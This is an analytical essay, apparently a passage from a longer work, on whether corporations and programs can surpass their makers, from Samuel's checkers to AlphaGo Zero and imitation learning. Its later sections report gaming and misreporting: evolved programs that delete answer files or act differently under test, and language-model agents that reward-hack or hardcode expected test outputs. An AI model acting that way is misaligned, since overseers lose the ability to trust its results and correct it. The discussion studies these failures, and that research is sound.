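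Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and vastly outperforms any existing system across many general fields, so no existing company can qualify. *Are corporations superintelligent* applies these categories to companies and finds them closest to the collective kind, since they can far surpass individuals on work that divides into many parts that one person can do.

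Yudkowsky bases his reply on that condition. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares designing an aircraft with playing Go. Thousands of Boeing engineers can design different parts at the same time and produce a much better aircraft than any one of them could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that needed to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. He cites Kasparov's victory as another example. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. Companies also have no advantage in speed, because a hundred people can't think one person's chain of thought a hundred times faster.

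The experiments with AI agents support his distinction, since teamwork improved their financial analysis but worsened their planning in *Minecraft*. The Go example is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a company can only pool its players' skills. In 2016, a company beat the best Go players by writing a program. If organisations count as intelligent, it seems arbitrary to exclude what they can do by making tools.

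Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a stricter standard. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, he reserves "super-human intelligence" for something at least as good as people at nearly every human skill, including music and social manipulation. A rich enough company could come close to this standard by hiring the best person in every field, but it would only match those people, and it would have to know whom to hire and when to let them decide. In his video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*, Robert Miles argues that excelling in one area isn't enough. SpaceX is better than any single engineer at designing rockets, but a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, and that doesn't make it a general superintelligence.

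Another test, from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, is whether an outsider can see a better way for the organisation to reach its goals. If companies always found the best strategy that people can think of, anyone could get the best nuclear plant people could design by writing a good enough contract. Outsiders often do see a company's mistakes before its managers correct them, but hindsight makes this look easier than it is, and many critics of companies have been wrong.

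Much of the disagreement is about what "superhuman" means. Both sides accept that Boeing surpasses any of its engineers at building aircraft and that it can make strategic mistakes its staff would have avoided. Companies are therefore good evidence that an organised group can far exceed its members at work that is easy to divide, but poor evidence about a single mind that surpasses people at everything, because no company has done that. Chollet treats the whole of civilisation as the designer, so in his view a company is too small to count as a maker.

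### The missing failures

Most of these institutional examples are successes. Boeing, Intel and the scientific journals are famous because they worked, while most companies that started alongside them have disappeared. Suppose 1,024 firms each make one important decision a year by tossing a coin, and go bankrupt if the decision is wrong. After ten years, about one firm should be left, with ten good decisions and no skill. Designing an airliner takes more than luck, but a long run of good strategy in one surviving company is weak evidence of skill unless we know how many others tried. The observation selection effect distorts the history of intelligence in a similar way.

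The MATLAB contest data are free of survivorship bias because MathWorks kept the 94% of entries that failed to take the lead. Nobody has a comparable record of failed companies, abandoned customs and forgotten research groups. Such a record might show that the practices we credit for a company's success were just as common among companies that failed.

The examples also lack a comparison group. Nobody can test what aircraft Boeing's employees would produce if each worked alone for thirty years with the same tools. Countries sometimes come closer to an experiment. Korea was one country until 1945, and the southern half, with a market economy, is now many times richer than the centrally planned north. This supports Hayek, but the two halves have also differed in their governments, allies and access to trade, and South Korea's government directed much of its early industrial growth. Both systems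 organise millions of people, so comparing them doesn't show how either would compare with the same people unorganised.

Researchers can test smaller parts of an institution. In a trial published in 2013, Bloom and colleagues had consultants teach standard management practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock, to a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants. Their productivity rose 17% in the first year compared with the other plants. The workers and most of the machines stayed the same, so better organisation must have produced nearly all of the gain.

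## Programs that outperform their programmers and their teachers

A program can surpass its makers while running on its own, whereas a company like Boeing surpasses its members but still needs people to do the work. The program may be much faster than its makers at applying rules they understand, learn from results they never saw, or combine the work of many teachers. Many programs do more than one of these, but each method has different limits.

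### Faster calculation

A pocket calculator follows rules that children learn at school, and anyone patient enough could do the same sums by hand. Most chess programs of the last century applied this idea to a harder task, using a method called minimax. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes the method in detail. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with a formula, such as one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose one move leads to +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or +2. The opponent would answer the first move with the reply that leads to −3, so the program chooses the second.

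Only the scoring formula requires much knowledge of chess, so a faster computer plays better without anyone learning more about the game. The program can also skip most of the positions. Once it has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it doesn't need to check the others. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) gives an example with eight possible moves in each position. Looking ten moves ahead means examining about a billion positions, which would have taken his computer over 1,000 hours. If the program happens to consider the best moves first, the shortcut reduces this to 66,000 positions and five minutes without changing the move it chooses.

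IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to get through the 36 billion it examined in three minutes. Grandmasters helped IBM's engineers with the openings and the scoring formula, but nobody on the team could play at Kasparov's level. Ashby had excluded this kind of victory from his question. In the 1950 article that Scientific American reprinted, the mathematician Claude Shannon thought the chief weakness of such a machine was that "it will not learn by its mistakes".

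### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better checkers than its programmer. Samuel supplied the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter. He didn't specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

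The simpler of Samuel's two methods was rote learning. The program stored the positions it met, along with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If it always looked three moves ahead and a later search ended at a stored position, that position's score already covered three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then store the new score and later look nine moves ahead. The program also needed a sense of direction to finish games it was winning. A player with two kings against one is winning in almost every position, so all moves look equally good, and the program could keep moving forever without finishing the game. Samuel fixed this by taking a little off the score for each move of delay. After storing about 53,000 positions, the program played like a better-than-average novice.

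The other method, which Samuel called generalisation, adjusted the weights in the scoring formula. After each move, the program compared the formula's score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead, which was usually more accurate. If the formula gave +2 and looking ahead gave −1, the program reduced the weights that had made the first score too high. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights this way while playing another copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. When Alpha kept losing, the procedure changed Alpha's weights drastically in case they had got stuck.

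Samuel decided what counted as doing well by fixing the weight for being ahead in pieces, and the program learned for itself how to win. If he had reversed the sign of that weight, the program would have become better and better at "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program has a much weaker record against strong players than its reputation suggests. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* still says it beat one of America's best. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes a rebuttal by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team wrote a much stronger program, Chinook. Nealey didn't win the Connecticut title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. According to Chinook's analysis, the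 game was a draw until Nealey moved his last man off his back row and gave the program a free king. The program later blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

Nealey won a rematch against the program by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were playing each other for the world championship. Samuel mentions a 1965 match in which Hellman won four games by post and drew a hurried one over the board. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls the program's later record against people "mixed", which is too favorable given these results.

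The program had therefore surpassed its programmer, but not the experts. Samuel said he was "not a very good checker player". He thought the main obstacle was his list of features. The program could change the features' weights but couldn't invent new features, so it soon stopped improving. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they couldn't put most of what they knew into words. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admitted that his hopes for a later scoring method "were never realized", and that even players below master level had learned to lead the program into positions it played badly. The program could play better than Samuel, but his understanding of checkers still limited how good it could get.

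The checkers program Chinook succeeded by methods closer to Deep Blue's. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* lists a database of 444 billion endgame positions, a narrow defeat in the 1992 world championship match and a victory in 1994, after the human champion withdrew because of illness. Experts had spent years tuning Chinook's weights by hand. In 2001, Schaeffer and two colleagues let a learning procedure set them instead, and the program played about as well as before.

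### TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero

Gerald Tesauro of IBM showed that a program could do without a list of features. His first strong backgammon program, Neurogammon, was a neural network that learned to imitate expert moves, including his own. In the early 1990s he wrote TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself. "TD" stands for temporal difference. After each turn, the program moves its previous estimate of the chance of winning a little closer to its new one. If the estimate goes from 60% to 70% and the program corrects a tenth of the difference, it now rates the earlier position at 61%. At the end of the game, it uses the actual result in place of an estimate. Over many games, the results influence its estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

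TD-Gammon started with random weights and only a description of the board, and became about as good as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added some of Neurogammon's features and let it play about 1.5 million games. That version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Luck with the dice could easily shift the result by ten points, so it shows only that the two were close in skill. TD-Gammon preferred a way of playing certain opening rolls that most experts thought inferior, and many experts later adopted it.

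Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned from human games before it played against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, along with an estimate, *v*, of who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, spending more of them on moves that look promising. The network's probabilities, *p*, are its first guess, and the search produces a better set, π. If *z* is the game's result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training reduces

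(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part makes the network better at predicting the winner. The second makes its first guesses more like the moves it would choose after searching. The next search then starts from better guesses and produces better moves still. Samuel had used the same basic idea when he corrected his formula by looking ahead.

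AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a later version that had started from human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human players. It predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

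The program learned no more from each game than a person does, but it played 4.9 million games, which would take someone playing three a day almost 4,500 years. This supports Bigelow's suggestion that whether a machine outdoes its designer depends on how fast each gathers experience.

Self-play also leaves gaps, because a program gets little practice in positions that rarely arise in its own games. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that had learned in a similar way. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses in it. Professionals would easily recognise the danger. A program can therefore be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still have flaws that a good amateur can exploit.

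### What the rules of a game supply

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal, how each move changes the board, and who has won at the end. A computer can therefore play millions of games and score them all correctly without a human opponent or referee. Self-play also provides an evenly matched opponent, which makes each result more informative. A beginner with a 1% chance of winning learns only about 0.08 bits from the average result, while a player who wins half the time learns a full bit.

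Perfect play follows logically from a game's rules, although nobody can work it out for Go, so Samuel could still have said that DeepMind's programmers put everything into the program when they typed the rules. The programmers also chose the kind of network and search, and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value.

Samuel pointed out in 1959 that many problems of economic importance lack definite, known rules. A doctor can't try a treatment on a million copies of the same patient, and no one tells a jury afterwards whether its verdict was correct. In fields like medicine and law, programs have mostly learned from what people write and do, so their teachers' ability seems more likely to limit them.

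### Imitating many experts

Transcendence is the case in which a model trained to imitate several experts outperforms the best of them. The definition comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. Suppose there are *k* experts, and expert *i* gives answer *y* in situation *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). Each answer earns some reward, and *R*(*f*) is the average reward of whoever answers according to *f*. A trained model, *f̂*, transcends its teachers if

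*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ).

The comparison is with the expert who does best on average, so the model doesn't have to beat every expert at every question.

Zhang and colleagues first prove that plain imitation cannot do this in their setting. They assume that all the experts contribute equally to the training data in every situation. A perfect imitator then gives each answer as often as the experts do on average. Its reward is

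*R*(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ max *R*(*f*ᵢ),

because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. Using such a model is like picking an expert at random for each question. More data or a bigger network won't help, since the proof already assumes unlimited data and perfect imitation. For this special case, the ceiling claim is a theorem.

A model can get around the theorem by not drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities. Language models have a setting called temperature, τ, which usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero, the model gives only the most probable answer. That answer has the most combined support from the experts, so choosing it is in effect a vote among them.

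Take three chess players in a position with one good move and three errors, and suppose a model imitates them perfectly.

| Player | Good move | Error A | Error B | Error C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Second expert | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Third expert | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Model, τ = 1 | 40% | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| Model, τ = 0.5 | 57% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| Model, τ near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

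At τ = 1 the model does worse than the first expert, as the theorem requires. At τ = 0.5 it does better than all three experts, and when τ is near zero it always finds the good move, although no expert finds it more than half the time. Lowering τ helps because only one expert makes each error, so the good move is the most common choice overall.

Now suppose all three experts are as good as before, but their mistakes are always error A. The model then gives the good move a probability of 40% and A a probability of 60%, so at a low temperature it always chooses A. Shared errors make the majority wrong here, as they do in Condorcet's theorem. Even a single expert is enough if their mistakes are random, because each particular mistake will be less common than the right answer.

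### Chess players rated 1000

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on games from the website Lichess. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. Each network learned to predict the next character in a written record of a game. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a view of the board. They then estimated its rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

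At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. For the first network this is a large improvement on its teachers, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent should get about 95% of the points in games between them. At a temperature of 1, neither network surpassed its best teachers. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its best teachers at any temperature.

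The gains came mostly from a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which the vote removes.

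Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but 1500 players share gaps in their knowledge, so they don't resemble 2000 players who make random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the data from stronger players. However, that comparison covers mainly openings and endgames, and the experiment never changed the variety of moves while keeping the players' strength the same.

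The size of the networks could also explain the result. Two networks with different teachers reached about the same level, which might be the limit for networks of that size playing without seeing the board. Training a much larger network on the same games would help distinguish between the explanations. Either way, removing blunders can't make a model play better than its teachers would at their best, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

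### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can surpass its teachers. To study all three, they used simulated experts to generate text about fictional people and places, so that the models couldn't already know the answers.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random fraction of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most probable answer got more than 80% right. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the others spread their errors over many false ones.

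Skill selection works even when people share misconceptions, if experts write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% at τ = 1, beating both experts without any vote. The earlier theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that every expert contributes equally in every situation. If both write equally about everything, the imitator scores 60%, and if each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 42%.

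In the corresponding experiment, some experts knew only 1% of the facts. When there were enough experts and they strongly tended to write about their own subjects, the model answered almost every question correctly. This probably explains much of the breadth of chatbots' knowledge, since no person knows cryptography, international law and Russian literature as well as specialists do. The effect depends on non-experts writing relatively little about a subject, which is more plausible for cryptography than for diets.

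Skill generalisation means answering questions that none of the teachers could answer. One expert might know who designed a bridge and another where that designer was born, but neither alone can say where the bridge's designer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of fact, along with examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that required two experts' knowledge, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the basic facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

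The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but had difficulty combining them. Writing down the designer's name splits the question into two simpler ones, each of which some expert could have answered. But the missing knowledge was still only one step away from what the experts had written. The taxonomy leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. AlphaGo Zero did something like this with Go, but it learned from results rather than from teachers.

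### Weak teachers and strong students

A student can also surpass a teacher because it already knows more. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model label examples and then trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how far the student got from the teacher's score towards the score it reached with correct labels:

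(student − teacher) / (score with correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, its student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the teacher's student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or 50% of the gap. On language tasks, ordinary training recovered roughly half the gap. A method that encouraged the student to favor its own confident answers recovered nearly 80% when the weakest models were the teachers. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10%.

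The small model taught GPT-4 only in a narrow sense. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from human writing, and the small model's labels mostly indicated which part of that knowledge to use.

### General systems in mathematics

General language models learn from human writing and, in later training, often from results that a computer can check. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Each model scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, which about one in ten contestants receives. Both failed on the sixth problem, which a few students solved. People wrote the problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score could not have shown that a model had surpassed mathematicians as a whole.

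New results, such as AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices, are a better test of that. Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean serves part of the purpose in mathematics that the rules serve in Go, because it can reject a wrong proof without having a correct one to compare it with. But mathematicians still have to judge whether a theorem was worth proving.

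## Whether the products pursue what they were selected for

Like Lean, every test checks only what someone built it to check. A product that passes may still do something its maker never wanted when conditions change.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to evolve simulated animals with neural networks that could learn which objects were poisonous. Each generation, they changed which objects were edible so that evolution couldn't build in the answers. The networks that scored best had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating every second object. Randomising the order solved the problem.

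While food and poison alternated, "eat what is safe" and "eat every second object" earned the same score, so selection could not favour the first. Most tests give many different rules the same score. Suppose a program has to answer yes or no to each of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits, and somebody checks a million of its answers. The other 48,576 answers could be anything, so 2 to the power of 48,576 different rules would get a perfect score. Which one the maker gets depends on what variation or training tends to produce first, which is often a simple rule. More testing reduces the number of possible rules but can't cover conditions that don't exist yet.

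### The argument from contraception

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this reasoning to human beings in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. Genes couldn't give anyone the aim of spreading genes, a concept that took people thousands of years to form, but they could give people a liking for sex and sweet food, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time. Technology later let people have these pleasures without the reproductive benefit. Yudkowsky's earlier *Thou Art Godshatter* makes the same point by imagining beings who care only about their genes and would give up candy as soon as it interfered with reproduction.

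Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI system trained until it behaves well may likewise have aims that match its developers' only in conditions like those it was trained in.

*A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, answers the objection that many people do want children by saying that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks pay their donors, whereas a man who wanted to spread his genes would pay the bank. The page also describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecules and prevents every disease. It predicts that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, which would mean that they care about children and not about genes. Unlike the sperm bank example, this prediction is a guess about a technology nobody has.

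*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects that humans are enormously successful, measured by the number of copies of their genes. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. One reply is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, regardless of population size. Another is that past growth doesn't show what people will do with future technology. Even so, human population growth shows that a product can have aims quite different from its selection criterion and keep satisfying it for a very long time.

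*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the use of fitness as the standard. On this view, fitness only measures how strongly selection acts, and selection acts on traits such as enjoying sex. People still have those traits, so they do what selection favoured, and AI systems should probably do so too. This is partly a dispute about words, since a developer who has selected for a trait still needs to know whether it will have the results she wants in new conditions.

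### Pope's objection

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the comparison in terms of an outer algorithm that repeatedly edits an inner one. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, the training procedure is the outer algorithm and the player is the inner one. In human history, evolution was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one.

Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the brain is itself a learner. Evolution supplied its reward system, which makes sugar pleasant and injury painful, but people learned most of their behaviour from experience. Evolution did not correct people as they learned habits that reduced their fitness. If a brain makes two updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Developers, by contrast, directly adjust the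 connections that produce an AI system's behaviour, and they choose the examples and rewards.

Contraception then looks like a different kind of case. A modern person grew up in the city with roughly the reward system her ancestors had, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved, so Pope regards her and them as two separate training runs on different data. He thinks developers could repeat evolution's result only if they built a second learner into their system, gave it rewards that leave out what they want, let it do about a billion times more optimisation than they do themselves, and then never supervised it. He compares this to a carmaker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have little to learn from that.

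Dogs may be a better comparison, according to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, because breeders choose both the dogs' surroundings and the traits to reward. Most dogs rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions come mainly from breeds selected for aggression. But superintelligent dogs might, according to the same essay, replace us with owners they liked better. Breeding has made dogs friendly in the homes where people keep them, but this is again evidence only about the conditions tested.

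*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* criticises Pope's conclusion that forecasters should stop citing evolution. Hardly any precedents would be left if we dismissed every one whose mechanism is understood and doesn't carry over. This is a fair criticism of Pope's sweeping conclusion, but it doesn't challenge his account of the mechanism.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training differs greatly from natural selection, and think this makes matters worse. As *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* explains, natural selection had to fit its instructions for a brain into a small genome. Genes that made people real friends took less room than a complete guide to when pretending to be a friend would be useful. Training has far more room to work with. Meta's model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each,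 more than a thousand times as much as the genome. It could hold a vast collection of friendly responses without anything that amounts to caring about people.

A model with room for a complicated rule won't necessarily learn one in training, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that training still has some bias towards simple solutions. The direct adjustment they worry about also lets developers train away a bad habit once they have found it. Their argument is stronger when they say that a model can predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict drunken talk without getting drunk. The essay on breeding also accepts that a model may understand what its developers want and not act on it.

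Pope seems right about the history, so contraception is weak evidence of how often trained systems will end up with the wrong aims. But the argument about untested strings doesn't depend on evolution, because it applies to any product that people test in some conditions and use in others.

Learning how widely the effects of a training example spread could settle more of the dispute. Pope expects that training a model to act a certain way in one situation mostly leads it to act similarly in similar situations, which would make mistakes easy to correct. But researchers have found "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. If effects like that are common, corrections could have surprising results too. To study how the effects of training spread, researchers can train a model on cases where two rules agree,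 stop the training, and see which rule it follows where they differ.

It also matters whether a model keeps learning after its release. A model that learns from its own notes for months, with nobody checking what it learns, is more like Pope's description of a human being than a model whose connections stay fixed is. Yudkowsky and Soares's case would be much weaker if researchers could show that a model's representation of what its developers want controls its choices, rather than only helping it predict text. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* maintains that even poor evidence from trained models now tells us more than the analogy with evolution does. That is probably true, and it also applies to the reassuring analogy with dogs.

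### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Donald Campbell, whose theory of blind variation treats all creative thought as selection, also formulated Campbell's law about institutions: the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to measure.

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted customers to do more of their banking with it, and it measured success by the number of products each household held, with a target of eight. Branch staff could lose their jobs for missing sales quotas, and many met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016, regulators reported that staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards without permission. The bank had refunded $2.6 million in fees on them, a little over a dollar per account, so the accounts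 raised the number of products per household but brought in almost no business.

Wells Fargo had known for years that some staff were cheating. It dismissed about 5,300 people over five years but kept the quotas, which were in effect its selection criterion, so their replacements faced the same pressure.

People outside the bank eventually corrected this. The *Los Angeles Times* described the sales pressure in 2013, and the city sued in 2015. The bank dropped its sales targets in October 2016, a few weeks after regulators and the city imposed penalties of $185 million. In 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion to settle federal investigations into conduct that went back to 2002.

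Experiments suggest that outside checks often work. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where engineers dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Telling villages that an audit was certain, rather than 4% likely as usual, reduced the missing money by eight percentage points, though a good deal still went missing.

Auditors can also drift from their purpose. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, which gave those firms a reason to report low figures. Esther Duflo and three colleagues published a trial in 2013 in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories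 reduced their pollution.

Competition is a slower check. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that a firm's internal planning methods are fast but can be badly biased, while the market is slow but responds to real results. A firm that deceives itself for long enough loses money and closes. But competition corrects only drift that hurts the firm. Wells Fargo's customers couldn't leave over accounts they didn't know about, and its investors saw the inflated number of products as a sign of success.

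Nobody knows what share of such drift gets corrected, because drift that is never challenged may never be recorded. Lawsuits and audits leave records, but an organisation may pursue its measure instead of its purpose for fifty years without leaving any evidence of the change.

### Programs that exploit their score

Digital evolution removes most of the human motives from the problem. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes about it from 90 submissions. They looked for surprising stories, so the collection can't show how often evolved programs exploit their scores. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what they scored.

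One of the programs in the collection, GenProg, repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes sorted lists incorrectly, along with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and every variant then got full marks because there was nothing left to compare.

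Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida study, wanted to study evolution while preventing programs from copying themselves any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect how fast they copied themselves elsewhere.

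Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones, and the programs evolved to do the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and about half of its copies then ran faster in the real environment. He succeeded only when he tracked the actual copying rate along each line of descent and removed any program that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

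Some language models also raise their scores by exploiting gaps in a test instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that required tools and recorded how often they took such shortcuts. The rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One of those Claude models, Opus 4.5, completed 88.5% of the tasks, so a model can score well without cheating.

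*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model with a rate of only 0.6%. R1-Zero's training relied much more heavily on rewarding results, which one would expect to encourage exploits. The survey calls the comparison suggestive, which seems right because it covers only one pair of models, and their training also differed in other ways.

Bad tests make the problem much worse. *EvilGenie* (2025) included ambiguous programming problems, whose tests reject some answers that a reasonable reader would accept. Three coding agents wrote the expected test results directly into their programs on 0% to 2.1% of the clear problems, but on 22% to 44% of the ambiguous ones. The higher rates match two, three and four cases out of nine, so the sample may be tiny. The increase still makes sense, because an agent whose honest solution fails can pass only by fitting its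 program to the tests.

### Inspection and correction

| Product | Who could inspect it | Who could correct it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as products of natural selection | Nobody, until people began to study themselves | Only further selection | Over many generations |
| Wells Fargo's sales staff | Managers, reporters, regulators | Managers, courts, regulators | After more than ten years |
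| Evolved programs | The researchers | The researchers, by changing the score | As soon as they understood the exploit |
| Language models | Developers, and outsiders who can test behaviour | Mainly developers | Often by a later model |

In a sense, natural selection is still correcting the mismatch that contraception created. If a strong desire for children is partly genetic, it will spread because people who have it will leave more descendants, but this will take many generations. Wells Fargo's managers had the information and authority to end the quotas in a day, but the figures made the bank look successful. Ofria, who had nothing to gain from a misleading number, changed his test twice.

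AI developers are somewhere between Ofria and the bank. They can retrain a model within months, and *EvilGenie* found that reward hacking had fallen over time in Anthropic's reasoning models, though it warns that the cheating may only have moved to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the early reports of reward hacking in Claude models as resolved in recent ones. But its test has only twenty tasks, and even with three attempts at each, a model that cheated on one attempt in twenty would have about a 5% chance of showing no cheating at all. Developers also compete on published scores, so they have a reason to want high scores as well as accurate ones.

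Inspection is hardest when a product behaves differently under test. Ofria's programs did so without understanding anything, because his test deleted the variants that ran fast while he was measuring them. Improving the test environment only partly helped. He finally solved the problem by measuring the programs in the environment where they normally ran.

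## Whether the precedents extend to machines that design machines

AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than anyone at DeepMind, but it can't design a better Go program. A machine that was better than its makers at designing machines could make a better designer, which could make a better one still. The best-known version of this argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

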